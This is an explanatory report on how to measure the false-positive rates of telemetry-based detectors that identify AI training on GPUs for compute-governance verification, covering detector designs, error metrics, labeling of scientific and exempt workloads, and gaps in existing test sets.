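# Benchmark workload suites for measuring the false-positive rates of AI training detectors

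## Training detectors and the false-positive rate

A training detector is a classifier or statistical test that uses hardware measurements to decide whether a set of chips is training a neural network. These measurements, called telemetry, include power draw, temperature, memory use and data transfer, but not the program, the data or the model. AI governance researchers build detectors because any limit on training AI models would need a way to check that operators of large computing sites comply. A detector can miss training, or it can flag a program that is doing something else, which is a false positive. The false-positive rate is hard to measure because it depends on which non-training programs the tester runs.

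Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that governments verify rules on advanced training runs by monitoring the hardware, because these runs occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised accelerators for weeks or months. Developers are reluctant to show their weights, data or code to a regulator, and even more reluctant to show them to a rival state, so verification must work without exposing them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers of verification that might do this: security features inside the chips, taps on the data that chips exchange, analogue sensors such as power meters, and three layers that depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).

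Much of this does not need a detector. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware saves occasional snapshots of the network's weights, and an inspector later matches them against the developer's record of the run. Baker and colleagues want analogue sensors mainly to estimate how much computation took place and check whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also covers the amount of computation and not its type. A detector identifies the type, and the proposals that depend on this most treat training differently from inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point to an international agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues in 2025, that would restrict or prohibit training above certain sizes and allow inference. Rahman and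 Tajdari also point to schemes in which cloud companies keep records of what their customers run.

No law in force appears to depend on a detector. The one legal rule that Rahman and Tajdari cite is US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report their own training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The White House rescinded the order in January 2025. Published error rates therefore come from laboratory tests and simulations, and nobody has yet had to act on one.

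### Where the telemetry comes from

The easiest signals to collect come from counters already on the chip. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters that NVIDIA's management library, NVML, exposes on its GPUs: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host computer. They read them once a second, which does not measurably slow the job. However, the software that reads the counters is under the operator's control. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress such counters, and that even high-end chips have no sealed log of their own use. Their alternative is to send the chip timed puzzles and infer from slow answers that it is doing other work. This method indicates how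 busy the chip is, but gives much less information about what it is running.

A probe outside the chip avoids the trust problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, monitored the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200 with a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changing current in the wires it surrounds. They took five-second recordings at ten million samples a second, a higher rate than they needed because nearly all the spectral power of AI work lay below about 20 kHz. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of probe at about 200,000 samples a second and recorded 23.4 hours, enough to test a detector as an all-day monitor.

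The power meter for a whole facility is the measurement point furthest from the chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue that a real agreement would rarely give a verifier access to individual GPUs, and that a meter at the rack or the building's input is more likely. Such a meter measures only the combined power of everything behind it. Their method has modest requirements for the meter, which must sample at least twice a second and average over no more than half a second. However, they generated all their power traces from a model of a datacentre, and nobody has yet checked the method against measurements from a real facility.

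### The mark that training leaves

Training repeats a three-phase step. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of data through the network and computes how wrong the output is. In the backward pass, it works out how much each weight contributed to the error. In the optimiser update, it changes the weights. Inference uses only forward passes.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training should use about three times the energy of inference for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a constraint that no developer can engineer away. The ratio is of limited direct use because a power meter doesn't measure how much text is processed, and any heavy computation can draw a lot of power. Much of the information is in the shape and rhythm of the power trace. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update was the most recognisable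 part of the training step. Memory bandwidth probably limits the update, so the arithmetic units have less to do and the current dips briefly, with a spectrum weighted towards low frequencies.

Training on many chips adds a communication phase. The chips usually process different data and must combine their results before each update, in an exchange called an all-reduce. Because they all compute and then communicate at the same time, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues, drawing on a grid-stability study by Ko and Zhu, describe a cycle that repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, with the compute phase filling 55–80% of it and power dropping by about 30% while the chips synchronise. The cycle's frequency drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip.

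The facility meter and the single-GPU probe detect different signals. The facility meter picks up the deep power cycle that comes from synchronisation between GPUs. On one A100 GPU working alone, Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of only about 0.4% of the board's power, and the single-GPU probe registers the optimiser update instead. A program that causes a false positive on one channel may not cause one on the other, so the false-positive rate for one is a poor guide to the rate for the other.

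### From signal to flag

Rahman and Tajdari's detector is typical of the learned kind. They cut the telemetry into short slices and reduce each slice to 166 numbers, such as averages, spreads and measures of how strongly the signal repeats. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then gives each slice a score, and the detector flags the slice if the score exceeds a threshold. In the version they propose to deploy, one forest decides whether the work is machine learning at all, and a second decides whether machine learning is training or inference. Gargiulo and Kulp use the same two stages. Rahman and Tajdari fit the second forest only to examples of training and inference, so if the first stage mistakes another program, such as a physics simulation, for machine learning, the second has to classify it as training or inference even though it is neither.

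Kimpson and colleagues use a hand-designed test. They compute a spectrum for each 16-second frame of the power trace and measure how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz rises above the frame's typical level. They then find the path through successive frames with the highest total score, subtracting a penalty for every jump in frequency. The calculation uses nothing specific to neural networks, and the path's average score is high when one rhythm persists throughout the trace and its frequency drifts slowly.

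Kimpson's single-author study fits a model only to recordings of work that the operator has declared, and flags whatever departs from them. Under this design, an undeclared simulation should raise an alarm, and a false positive is an alarm on declared work. An alarm on an undeclared weather model could therefore be correct for this detector but a false positive for one that looks specifically for AI training.

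### Why scientific computing is the hard case

Rendering and cryptocurrency mining also keep GPUs busy but have little reason to synchronise thousands of them every second, whereas simulations often need to. A typical weather or fluid-dynamics code divides space into blocks and assigns one to each accelerator. At each time step, the accelerators update their blocks and swap boundary values with their neighbours. Many codes also compute a global sum or minimum at each step, for instance to choose the length of the next one, using an all-reduce, the same type of operation that training uses to combine results. Large simulations run like this for days on up to tens of thousands of GPUs and save checkpoints along the way, as training does. A rule that ignores small jobs would not exclude these simulations.

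Simulation codes vary in how closely they resemble training. A simulation has no optimiser update, and much scientific work uses 64-bit arithmetic, whereas training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. A time step can last milliseconds or minutes. A code that takes 21 steps a second would seem to fall well outside the band that Kimpson and colleagues search, but a meter that samples 20 times a second without first filtering the signal would record the 21 Hz cycle as 1 Hz, so the code could still be flagged. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their test can establish that a workload has a persistent, training-shaped schedule, but not that the computation is training. In their simulations, an artificial non-AI loop with such a schedule set off the alarm. Finding out how many real codes behave like that loop requires testing real codes.

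### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix sets what the detector did against what the chips were really doing. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other runs | 24 | 776 | 800 |
| Total | 214 | 786 | 1,000 |

The second row holds the negative workloads, the programs that the detector should not flag under the definition of training in use. Four measures follow from the table:

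- The **false-positive rate** is the share of negatives that the detector flags: 24 of 800, or 3%.
- **Specificity** is the share of negatives that it leaves alone: 776 of 800, or 97%. The two always add up to 100%, so a paper that gives one has given the other.
- **Recall**, or the detection rate, is the share of training that it catches: 190 of 200, or 95%.
- The **precision of alarms** is the share of alarms that are correct: 190 of 214, or about 89%. Unlike the other three it depends on how common training is, and it falls when training is rare.

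Abstracts tend to lead with accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, which is 96.6% for Gargiulo and Kulp's detector. Accuracy can mislead when a detector uses three classes, as theirs does. If their detector labels a sorting routine as inference, accuracy falls, but the error is not a false positive for training.

The 3% is also an average over all the workloads in the second row. Suppose 700 of the 800 negatives were inference workloads, of which 3 were flagged, and the other 100 were simulations, of which 21 were flagged. The false-positive rate on simulations would then be 21%, and a tester who left simulations out would report a rate of 0.4%.

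Every one of these figures moves with the threshold. Rahman and Tajdari observe that a regulator hunting for covert training might accept extra false positives to catch every run, while a cloud company would not want to flag legitimate customers. Other researchers fix the false-positive rate first. They score a collection of negatives and place the threshold so that only a chosen fraction α exceeds it:

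P(score > threshold | negative workload) = α

Kimpson and colleagues mostly set α at 1%, and Kimpson set it at 5%. A false-positive rate set this way is an input to the experiment. It holds for programs similar to those used to set the threshold, but may not hold for others. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated inference over a background of small training jobs.

### Windows, runs and applications

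An error rate also needs a unit, which can be a window (a few seconds or minutes of telemetry), a run (one execution of a program) or an application (the program itself). Rahman and Tajdari's main result comes from 26,496 overlapping 30-second windows cut from 1,396 runs. Windows from the same run look alike, so they kept each run's windows together when they split the data for fitting and testing. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each of their 25 non-AI workloads ten times, so their 250 recordings cover only 25 programs.

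The false-positive rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted per window, per run or per application. Suppose a detector has a 1% false-positive rate on five-minute windows, and a regulator treats a run as suspect if any window is flagged. A day has 288 such windows, so if errors were independent, about 94% of day-long non-training runs would be treated as suspect (1 − 0.99^288). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since some programs may have activity patterns that get them flagged all day while others are never flagged. In that case, the share of applications that trigger false positives is more informative.

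Detector designers combine windows before raising an alarm. Kimpson's monitor raises one only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged, and the study reports false alarms per hour and the fraction of time spent in alarm. Kimpson and colleagues accumulate evidence over the day under a rule designed to limit false alarms to one run in a thousand. The rule raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days on which inference had replaced the main training run.

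### Where the test programs could come from

Existing benchmark suites could supply scientific programs for such tests, although they were built to compare computers. MLPerf HPC, from the industry consortium MLCommons, times how fast large machines train neural networks on scientific data, so whether its programs count as negatives depends on the rule in question. The SPEC HPC codes, from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, are scientific applications packaged to run repeatably on different processors and accelerators. Exascale proxy applications are small programs that imitate the main computation of much larger scientific codes, and many come from the US Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project. Linpack solves a very large system of linear equations, and the Top500 list uses it to rank supercomputers.

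## Which workloads count as negatives

Testers have to write down what a flag means before they label any program in the suite, because that definition determines which flags are false positives. Suppose a detector flags a university group that is training a neural network to recognise storms. The flag is correct if it means "these chips are training a neural network", but it is a false positive if it means "these chips are doing training that the rule restricts" and the rule exempts weather research.

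### Two questions to ask of every workload

A run is training in the technical sense if it updates a neural network's parameters. For policy purposes, the question is whether it is covered training, meaning training that a given rule applies to, for instance because of its size or purpose.

Detector researchers have mostly worked on the technical question. Rahman and Tajdari ask whether a monitored GPU "is being used for training", and their positives include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) and very small jobs, such as an image classifier learning from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny images. Gargiulo and Kulp do the same, and include low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that updates only a small fraction of the weights. Their non-AI programs include layer normalisation, a large softmax and 16-bit matrix multiplication, all building blocks of neural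 networks. Those labels are correct for the technical question, since a chip that multiplies matrices in a loop updates no parameters.

Written rules are much narrower. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) presumes that a model is general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's duties, if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and adds further duties. A model trained only to predict weather, simulate physical systems or play chess is outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP. California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, and applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Neither law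 relies on a detector, but they illustrate what "covered" might mean in a rule that did.

The table applies both questions to five workloads, under an invented rule that covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. One workload, CosmoFlow, trains a network to estimate four cosmological parameters from simulated maps of dark matter. Farrell, Emani and colleagues describe it in *MLPerf HPC* (2021).

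| Workload | Does it update a neural network's parameters? | Is it covered training? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | No (negative) | No (negative) |
| Language-model inference | No (negative) | No (negative) |
| CosmoFlow | Yes (positive) | No (negative) |
| Fine-tuning below the size limit | Yes (positive) | No (negative) |
| Frontier training run | Yes (positive) | Yes (positive) |

The two questions give different labels for CosmoFlow and small fine-tuning jobs, and a tester can't settle those labels by studying the program more closely. Two identical fine-tuning jobs can have different policy labels because different companies run them. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If that figure is unknown, the limit is a third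 of 10^23 or of 10^25 FLOP, depending on the type of model, according to the law firm Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025). But when the original developer does the fine-tuning, the Commission treats it as a further stage in the life of the same model and counts the compute towards that model's total.

Some inference is a negative for the technical question but can count towards training compute for the policy question. Developers often use one model to write text on which they train another. If that text is not public, the European Commission counts the inference used to generate it, including any samples the developer discards, towards the new model's cumulative training compute. It does not count the training of a reward model, a network that scores another model's answers during training, although this updates parameters. For the policy question, a tester should list the generation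 of training text separately from ordinary inference, because the two differ only in what happens to the text afterwards, which a power meter cannot measure.

### The same detector at 1.25% and 21%

A tester puts 100 runs through a detector. Eighty are ordinary simulations and 20 train neural networks on scientific data. The detector flags all 20 training runs and 1 of the simulations.

| What a flag claims | Negatives in the suite | Negatives flagged | False-positive rate |
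|---|---|---|---|
| "This is training" | 80 simulations | 1 | 1/80 = 1.25% |
| "This is covered training", with scientific training exempt | 80 simulations and 20 scientific training runs | 21 | 21/100 = 21% |

The precision of alarms changes even more, from 20 correct alarms out of 21 to none.

The 21% is an average of two very different rates. Let *w* be the share of the negatives that are exempt training, *s* the share of simulations that the detector flags, and *r* the share of exempt training that it flags. Then:

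false-positive rate on the policy question = (1 − *w*) × *s* + *w* × *r*

The policy rate here is 0.8 × 1.25% + 0.2 × 100% = 21%. A detector that made no technical mistakes (*s* = 0, *r* = 1) would still have a policy rate of 20%. Making the detector better at recognising scientific training raises the rate. The rate mostly reflects how much exempt training the tester included. With 5 scientific training runs in the suite instead of 20, it would be 6/85, or about 7%.

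The gap can be even wider for a real detector. Rahman and Tajdari used about 117 GPU-hours. If every chip had run at the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100, about 10^15 operations a second, the whole study would have used roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP (some of their chips were faster, but not by enough to matter). That is hundreds of times below the lowest EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP. Their published false-positive rate is 3.06%, and their precision and recall together imply that the detector flagged about 54% of all windows. Under a rule that covered only runs above 10^23 FLOP, every window would be a negative, so the false-positive rate would be about 54%. They built the detector to answer the technical question, so this isn't a criticism of it, but the 3% figure shouldn't be used to support a rule with a size threshold.

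The claims behind other detectors match neither question exactly. Kimpson and colleagues, for instance, simulate inference sites where a tenth of peak power goes to four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs. A false positive means the detector mistook such a site for one with a single dominant training run. This test is closer to the policy question than a test on single GPUs can be, because it allows for some permitted training.

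### Simulations that contain a neural network

Some scientific codes are hard to label even when the question is clear. Many simulations now use a trained network in place of a slow part of the calculation, such as cloud formation in a climate model. The network's weights stay fixed, so the program is doing inference and counts as a negative on both questions.

Some molecular dynamics programs, which move atoms in small time steps, use a neural network to estimate the energy of each arrangement of atoms. These programs should count as negatives, but a tester should not file them under ordinary inference, because they run a backward pass through the network at every step and ordinary inference has none. They need the backward pass to calculate the force on each atom, which is the rate at which the energy changes with the atom's position. It differentiates with respect to the positions and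 not the weights, so it takes roughly half the arithmetic of a training backward pass, and no optimiser update follows it. The missing update gives some reason to hope that a detector would not flag these programs, but Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings don't include any.

Other simulations train a neural network while they run. A fluid simulation might start with an accurate solver, train a network on the results to approximate the solver faster, switch to the network, and return to the solver when the network's predictions drift. Such a run is a positive on the technical question, however short the training phases are, because it updates a network's parameters. It will usually be a negative on the policy question because of its size or purpose.

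If the tester also counts errors by window, each window needs its own label. A five-minute window in which only the fluid solver was active is a negative, and a flag on it is a false positive even though the run as a whole contains training. The program therefore needs to log when each training phase starts and stops. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this labelling problem by choosing settings that ensured every five-second recording of training contained at least one complete optimiser update. The tester has no such control in a hybrid simulation, so some windows will contain both solver activity and training. These mixed windows are best reported separately, with the fraction of time spent on training, and left out of the headline rate.

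The label also depends on where the meter is. Hybrid codes often run simulations on some GPUs and train models on others, so a probe on one GPU would record a pure negative or a pure positive, while the building's meter would record the sum of both workloads.

### Adjoint codes: gradients without a network

Adjoint codes are the best test of whether a definition of training is precise, because they do almost everything that training does, but without a neural network. In seismic inversion, for example, geophysicists set off a vibration at the surface and use the recorded echoes to map the rock below. They guess a map, simulate how waves would travel through it, and compare the result with the recordings. The program then propagates the mismatch backwards in time through the same simulation to calculate how the error would change if the rock at each point were slightly different. It adjusts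 the map accordingly and repeats the process.

Weather centres do something similar before each forecast, using a method called four-dimensional variational assimilation. They take the observations from a period of several hours and look for the starting state of the atmosphere that best fits them. The program runs the weather model forward to compute the misfit, runs the model's adjoint backward to compute the gradient, and uses the gradient to correct the starting state.

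The mathematics is the same as in the backward pass of a neural network. Write the computation as a chain of steps, x(k+1) = F(x(k), m), where x is the state at each step and m is the set of values to be found. If J is the total error, the program works from the last step to the first:

λ(k) = (∂F/∂x)ᵀ λ(k+1) + ∂J/∂x(k)

gradient of J with respect to m = sum over k of (∂F/∂m)ᵀ λ(k+1)

For a neural network, x(k) is the output of layer k and m holds the weights. For seismic inversion, x(k) is the wave at time step k and m is the map of the rock. Weather assimilation solves for the starting state, so its gradient is λ(0) plus a term that keeps that state close to the previous forecast.

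Adjoint codes also use a cluster much like a training run that splits its data between chips. A seismic survey has many separate vibrations, which different GPUs can simulate independently, and the program adds up their gradients before it updates the map. The timing is probably different, because each forward or backward run can involve thousands of time steps. A full cycle, including the update, may take minutes, whereas large training runs repeat about once a second. Updates are therefore much rarer, which should make an adjoint code look less like training to a detector that relies on the optimiser's dip in power. This comparison is inferred from how the codes work, not measured. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI programs include no adjoint code, and the scientific programs that Rahman and Tajdari name are Fourier transforms and n-body simulations.

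Adjoint codes should be negatives on both questions because the values they update describe rock or air, not a neural network. This works only if the definition of training mentions neural networks. The European Commission defines the training compute of most models as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Seismic inversion would fit that wording on its own, but the Commission's guidelines cover only general-purpose AI models. A looser rule about "gradient-based optimisation at scale" would include the adjoint codes that oil companies and weather services run. In some seismic inversions, a neural network represents the map of the rock, and the program updates the network's weights. That is training, so the consistent label on the technical question is positive, even though the geophysicist is solving the same problem. A tester can report such codes as a separate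 stratum.

### Who should decide the exemptions

One view is that a detector should answer only the technical question and leave the policy question, including exemptions, to people. Coverage depends on facts that telemetry doesn't contain, such as what the model can generate, who is fine-tuning it, and how much compute went into it earlier. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their test would also detect permitted fine-tuning and training below a threshold. Determining which run produced a rhythm, and how large that run is, would require a separate energy measurement, which limits the estimate only weakly if the operator doesn't cooperate.

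Rules also change faster than test suites. The European Commission changed its 10^23 FLOP threshold after a public consultation, and it can adjust the 10^25 FLOP one. A detector fitted to one version of a rule would need new labels for the next, while the technical labels would still be valid. Leaving the decision to people also has a precedent. According to the Commission, a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify it within two weeks and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Officials then accept or reject the argument.

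The opposing view focuses on the burden that alarms create. In the worked example, the inspector receives 21 alarms, none of which is a violation. A rate of 1.25% does not show how many alarms the inspector must handle. Somebody has to explain each exempt run, which may involve showing an inspector the code or data that verification by telemetry was supposed to keep private. This may be tolerable for a company dealing with its own government, but an exemption that requires disclosure could be of very little use between rival states.

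Part of the policy question can also be answered from measurements. The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute from hardware use:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration, H the peak speed of each chip and U the fraction of that speed achieved. A verifier who knows that a job used 100 H100s for a day can set U to its maximum of 1 and get an upper bound of about 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, around a thousandth of the 10^25 threshold. No inspector needs to look at that job if the rule treats each run separately. If the rule adds up all the compute that goes into a model, as SB 53 does, the job could still be a late stage of a much larger training effort.

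A verifier can calculate an upper limit on a run's size and drop alarms for runs that fall well below the threshold, at least where the rule doesn't add runs together. People should decide the cases that depend on a run's purpose, because purpose is a poor target for a detector. To flag language-model training and ignore CosmoFlow, a classifier would have to separate two programs that repeat the same training step, using differences that no rule mentions, such as the shape of the data.

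Kimpson's monitor could handle purpose another way, because it learns what the operator has declared. An operator could in principle declare its exempt training, and the monitor would treat that training as normal. But the declared work in the study was only idle time and inference, so the measured false-alarm rate doesn't apply to a site that also declares training.

Whichever view a regulator takes, the suite needs both labels on every workload and separate counts for exempt training and for programs without training. A regulator can then put its own share of exempt training into the formula above and recalculate the rate without new test runs when a rule changes.

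## How narrow test sets understate false positives

Detector researchers have so far tested a narrow range of workloads. The error figures in the four detector studies from 2026 mostly cover language-model inference, single kernels and idle chips. None of the studies gives a separate false-positive rate for scientific applications, which are the non-training workloads most likely to resemble training.

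### The programs behind the published figures

Rahman and Tajdari have the widest collection, with 537 negative runs. Of these, 352 are inference runs: 264 with language models, 49 with image classifiers and 39 with other models, such as speech recognisers. The other 185 involved no machine learning. They are 65 scientific runs, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 recordings of idle GPUs and 14 miscellaneous runs.

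The false-positive rate of 3.06% covers windows from all of these runs, so a regulator can learn very little from it about the scientific ones. If every run contributed the same number of windows, a 3.06% rate across 537 runs would be equivalent to flagging every window in about 16 of them. The rate on scientific work could then be anywhere from zero, if none of those 16 runs were scientific, to about 25%, if all of them were.

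The number of programs behind the 185 runs is also unclear. Rahman and Tajdari count 19 non-ML workloads in their text and 16 in a table. Adding either figure to their 93 training and 40 inference workloads does not give their stated total of 162. They say the source code for every workload is in the project's repository, so anyone reusing the set can count the programs there. They also list workloads missing from the set, including inference for many users at once, data processing and predictive analytics, all of which are common in real datacentres.

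Gargiulo and Kulp have 170 recordings of inference and 250 of non-AI work, all from one H200 GPU. One of their 25 non-AI labels is an idle GPU. Nearly all the others are single operations, such as four kinds of matrix multiplication, two Fourier transforms, a convolution, a sort and several memory copies. Each ran in a continuous loop throughout its five-second recording. A real application combines many such operations and pauses between them to exchange data, write files or wait for the host computer, so its current can have a rhythm that a single looped operation lacks.

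Their 96.6% accuracy means about 32 errors in 930 recordings. The false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 7.5%, depending on how many of those errors were negatives that the detector labelled as training.

The other two studies do not try to cover a range of programs. In one, Kimpson and colleagues set their thresholds on simulated inference. In the other, Kimpson recorded one small language model (168 million parameters), idle time, and a few non-AI kernels and artificial loops.

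Rahman and Tajdari state that earlier researchers had already shown that telemetry can separate machine learning from other computing, but one of the works they cite doesn't support this. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released telemetry from 3,430 labelled jobs on a university cluster. Every job trained a neural network, so the dataset has no negatives and cannot yield a false-positive rate. The challenge was to tell 26 network architectures apart, and the best of the baseline support vector machines and random forests classified 93% correctly. Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific applications and parts of MLPerf. Rahman and Tajdari also cite a work by Weakley and colleagues whose title mentions classifying both HPC and machine-learning workloads. That is closer to the question, but they quote no error rate from it.

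Security researchers have worked on the related problem of separating a supercomputer's authorised workloads from programs that intruders run for profit. *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines* (Zou, Li and colleagues at Clemson University and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, 2020) reports a classifier that does this with over 95% accuracy on three generations of GPU. *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports the same figure on four generations. The negatives are a supercomputer's ordinary jobs, which a test of a training detector needs, but the positives are intruders' programs rather than training. The accuracy figure also doesn't determine the false-positive rate, because with equal numbers of authorised and illicit jobs, a classifier that is 95% accurate could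 flag anything from none to 10% of the authorised ones.

| Study | Negative workloads | Hardware | Reported error figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 352 inference runs; 65 scientific, 36 mining, 36 rendering or video, 34 idle, 14 other | Nine NVIDIA GPU models, up to 8 GPUs in one machine | 3.06% of negative windows flagged |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 170 inference recordings; 250 recordings of 25 non-AI labels | One H200 | 96.6% accuracy over three classes |
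| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated inference | None (simulation) | Threshold set to flag 1% |
| Kimpson | Declared work: 5 runs of text generation, 1 of prompt processing, 6 of idle time | One H200 | 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows flagged on the test day |
| Tang and colleagues | None | V100 GPUs in a university cluster | None possible |
| Zou and colleagues | Authorised supercomputer workloads | Three GPU generations | Over 95% accuracy |

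Supercomputing centres can often identify an application from its telemetry because each application uses the machine differently. For the same reason, a detector's results on ten programs are weak evidence of how it will perform on another program.

### Programs missing from the test

Kimpson and colleagues tested how badly a false-positive rate set using one kind of non-training program can fail for others. They simulated five-minute power traces, 200 for each type of load, and built three decision rules to separate training from inference. The first adds up several measures of how strong and steady the trace's rhythm is, and the second combines such measures by logistic regression. The third is a random forest modelled on Rahman and Tajdari's, which uses the shape of the trace.

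All three rules separated training from inference perfectly, even when Kimpson and colleagues changed the length of the traces, shifted the range of training rhythms or added heavy noise to the meter. The researchers then set each rule's threshold to flag 1% of the inference traces and tested the rules on five loads that were not training.

| Simulated load | Could an honest site produce it? |
|---|---|
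| Full training steps, with every update discarded | Unlikely; the researchers included it as a decoy |
| Gradients computed with no optimiser update | Possibly, since some scientific codes compute gradients |
| A non-AI kernel loop with a training-like cycle | Yes |
| A power controller that oscillates at 0.4 Hz | Yes |
| Inference requests that arrive in regular bursts | Yes |

Each rule flagged each load in at least 97% of traces, and in 100% of traces for 14 of the 15 combinations of rule and load.

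Kimpson and colleagues name the kernel loop and the power controller as benign loads that could get a compliant site flagged. They also point out that honest inference can be periodic, as when a group of servers only processes prompts under steady demand or runs a large batch of evaluations. They don't class the gradient-only load as benign. The table's "possibly" for that load is an inference from the adjoint codes and molecular dynamics programs described earlier, and nobody has checked whether the simulated trace resembles a real one.

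All of these traces are simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues made several of them by altering the model that generates training traces. The kernel loop, for example, is a simulated training run with half-second ramps between its phases, so it is unsurprising that the rules flagged it. The 97% is therefore not an estimate of how often real programs cause false positives. But the experiment shows that a detector with a measured false-positive rate of 1% can still flag nearly every run of a program that its test left out. The robustness checks did not reveal this because they varied the training, the inference and the meter without adding any other kind of program.

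A few such programs can raise the overall false-positive rate a lot. If one negative run in 20 at a real site behaved like the kernel loop and the rest behaved like the simulated inference, the rate would be about 6% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%).

On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation of 0.31–0.45 Hz from the card's power controller, inside the band that their main detector searches. It appeared when the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under constant load. A test set of idle GPUs and steadily looping kernels could therefore miss it. The oscillation may matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different cards do not oscillate in step. The researchers expect the combined oscillation of *N* cards to grow roughly as √*N*, while the oscillation from synchronised training grows as *N*. On 10,000 GPUs, the controller signal would be 100 times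 weaker relative to training than it is on one.

Kimpson and colleagues tried to avoid the need for test programs by calculating the threshold from a formula. The formula was for one of their simpler tests, which looks for a sharp peak in the spectrum and corrects for the number of frequencies it searches. On every kind of non-training trace they tried, the real false-positive rate was about 3.6 to 6 times the intended one. They went back to setting thresholds on example traces, so the choice of examples matters again.

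### Too many easy negatives

A test set can also give a low rate because it includes too much work that no detector would flag. Kimpson's headline result for the monitor fitted to declared work is one alarm in 8.8 hours of such work. About 8.35 of those hours were idle time, and only 0.475 were text generation. The monitor raised no alarms during text generation, but with so little data, the 95% upper bound on its alarm rate for that work is 6.3 per hour.

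A conventional classifier that Kimpson ran on the same recordings shows the dilution more clearly. It raised three alarms during text generation, or 6.3 an hour, and none during idle time. Pooling the two gives 0.34 alarms an hour, about 19 times lower. Kimpson reports text generation and idle time separately.

Idle time makes little difference to Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate. If their detector never flagged an idle GPU, leaving out the 34 idle runs would raise the rate only from 3.06% to about 3.3%, again assuming equal numbers of windows per run. Inference affects the rate more because it accounts for about two-thirds of their negative runs. That mix might represent the workloads of a cloud company that mostly sells inference, but it would not represent those of a national laboratory.

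### The same kind of work under different conditions

A false-positive rate measured on some examples of a type of program may not hold for other examples of that type. Language models first process the whole prompt at once, which mainly loads the arithmetic units, and then generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which mainly loads the memory. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain only prompt processing, by 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their detector should therefore be good at recognising prompt processing, but its measured false-positive rate may not hold for token generation.

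Kimpson refitted two versions of that detector to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and ran them on prompt processing by the 168-million-parameter model. The version fitted only to ordinary recordings flagged 2.4% of windows as training, while the version also fitted to disguised training flagged 100%. Neither version flagged any text generation. Kimpson observes that a verifier could not have told from either fit which result to expect.

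The average almost hid the failure. Kimpson had set a pass mark for the refitted detectors, which could flag at most 20% of declared inference. The second version passed with 16.7%, because the recordings contained 850 windows of text generation and only 170 of prompt processing:

(0% × 850 + 100% × 170) / 1,020 = 16.7%

The result has some weaknesses. The prompt-processing windows come from a single recording of about 14 minutes. On the original recordings, Kimpson's measurement chain reached an accuracy of only 91%, compared with the 97% that Gargiulo and Kulp report. It used fewer features, a much lower sampling rate and different filtering, and these differences may have caused some of the false positives.

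However, a further test suggests that they are not the whole explanation. Kimpson recorded 300 new traces following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, using the same GPU and probe as the test recordings, and fitted another classifier to them. It flagged none of the test day's text generation and all of the prompt processing. A classifier whose fitting data included the prompt-processing recording flagged only 4% of it. That 4% is probably optimistic because it was measured on data used in the fit, but it is far below 100%.

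The date of a recording matters too. Kimpson took ten windows spread over about four minutes of text generation, used them as the only reference for text generation, and repeated this with runs from three different days. On average, these references flagged 11% of the rest of their own run and 29% of text generation recorded on other days. Two runs that followed the same protocol two days apart flagged 22% of each other. By contrast, the full reference, which came from several sessions, flagged 5 of the 850 text-generation windows, or 0.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the short references had far less data and used a different flagging rule. Short references also perform poorly on their own run, so the change of day accounts for only part of the 29%.

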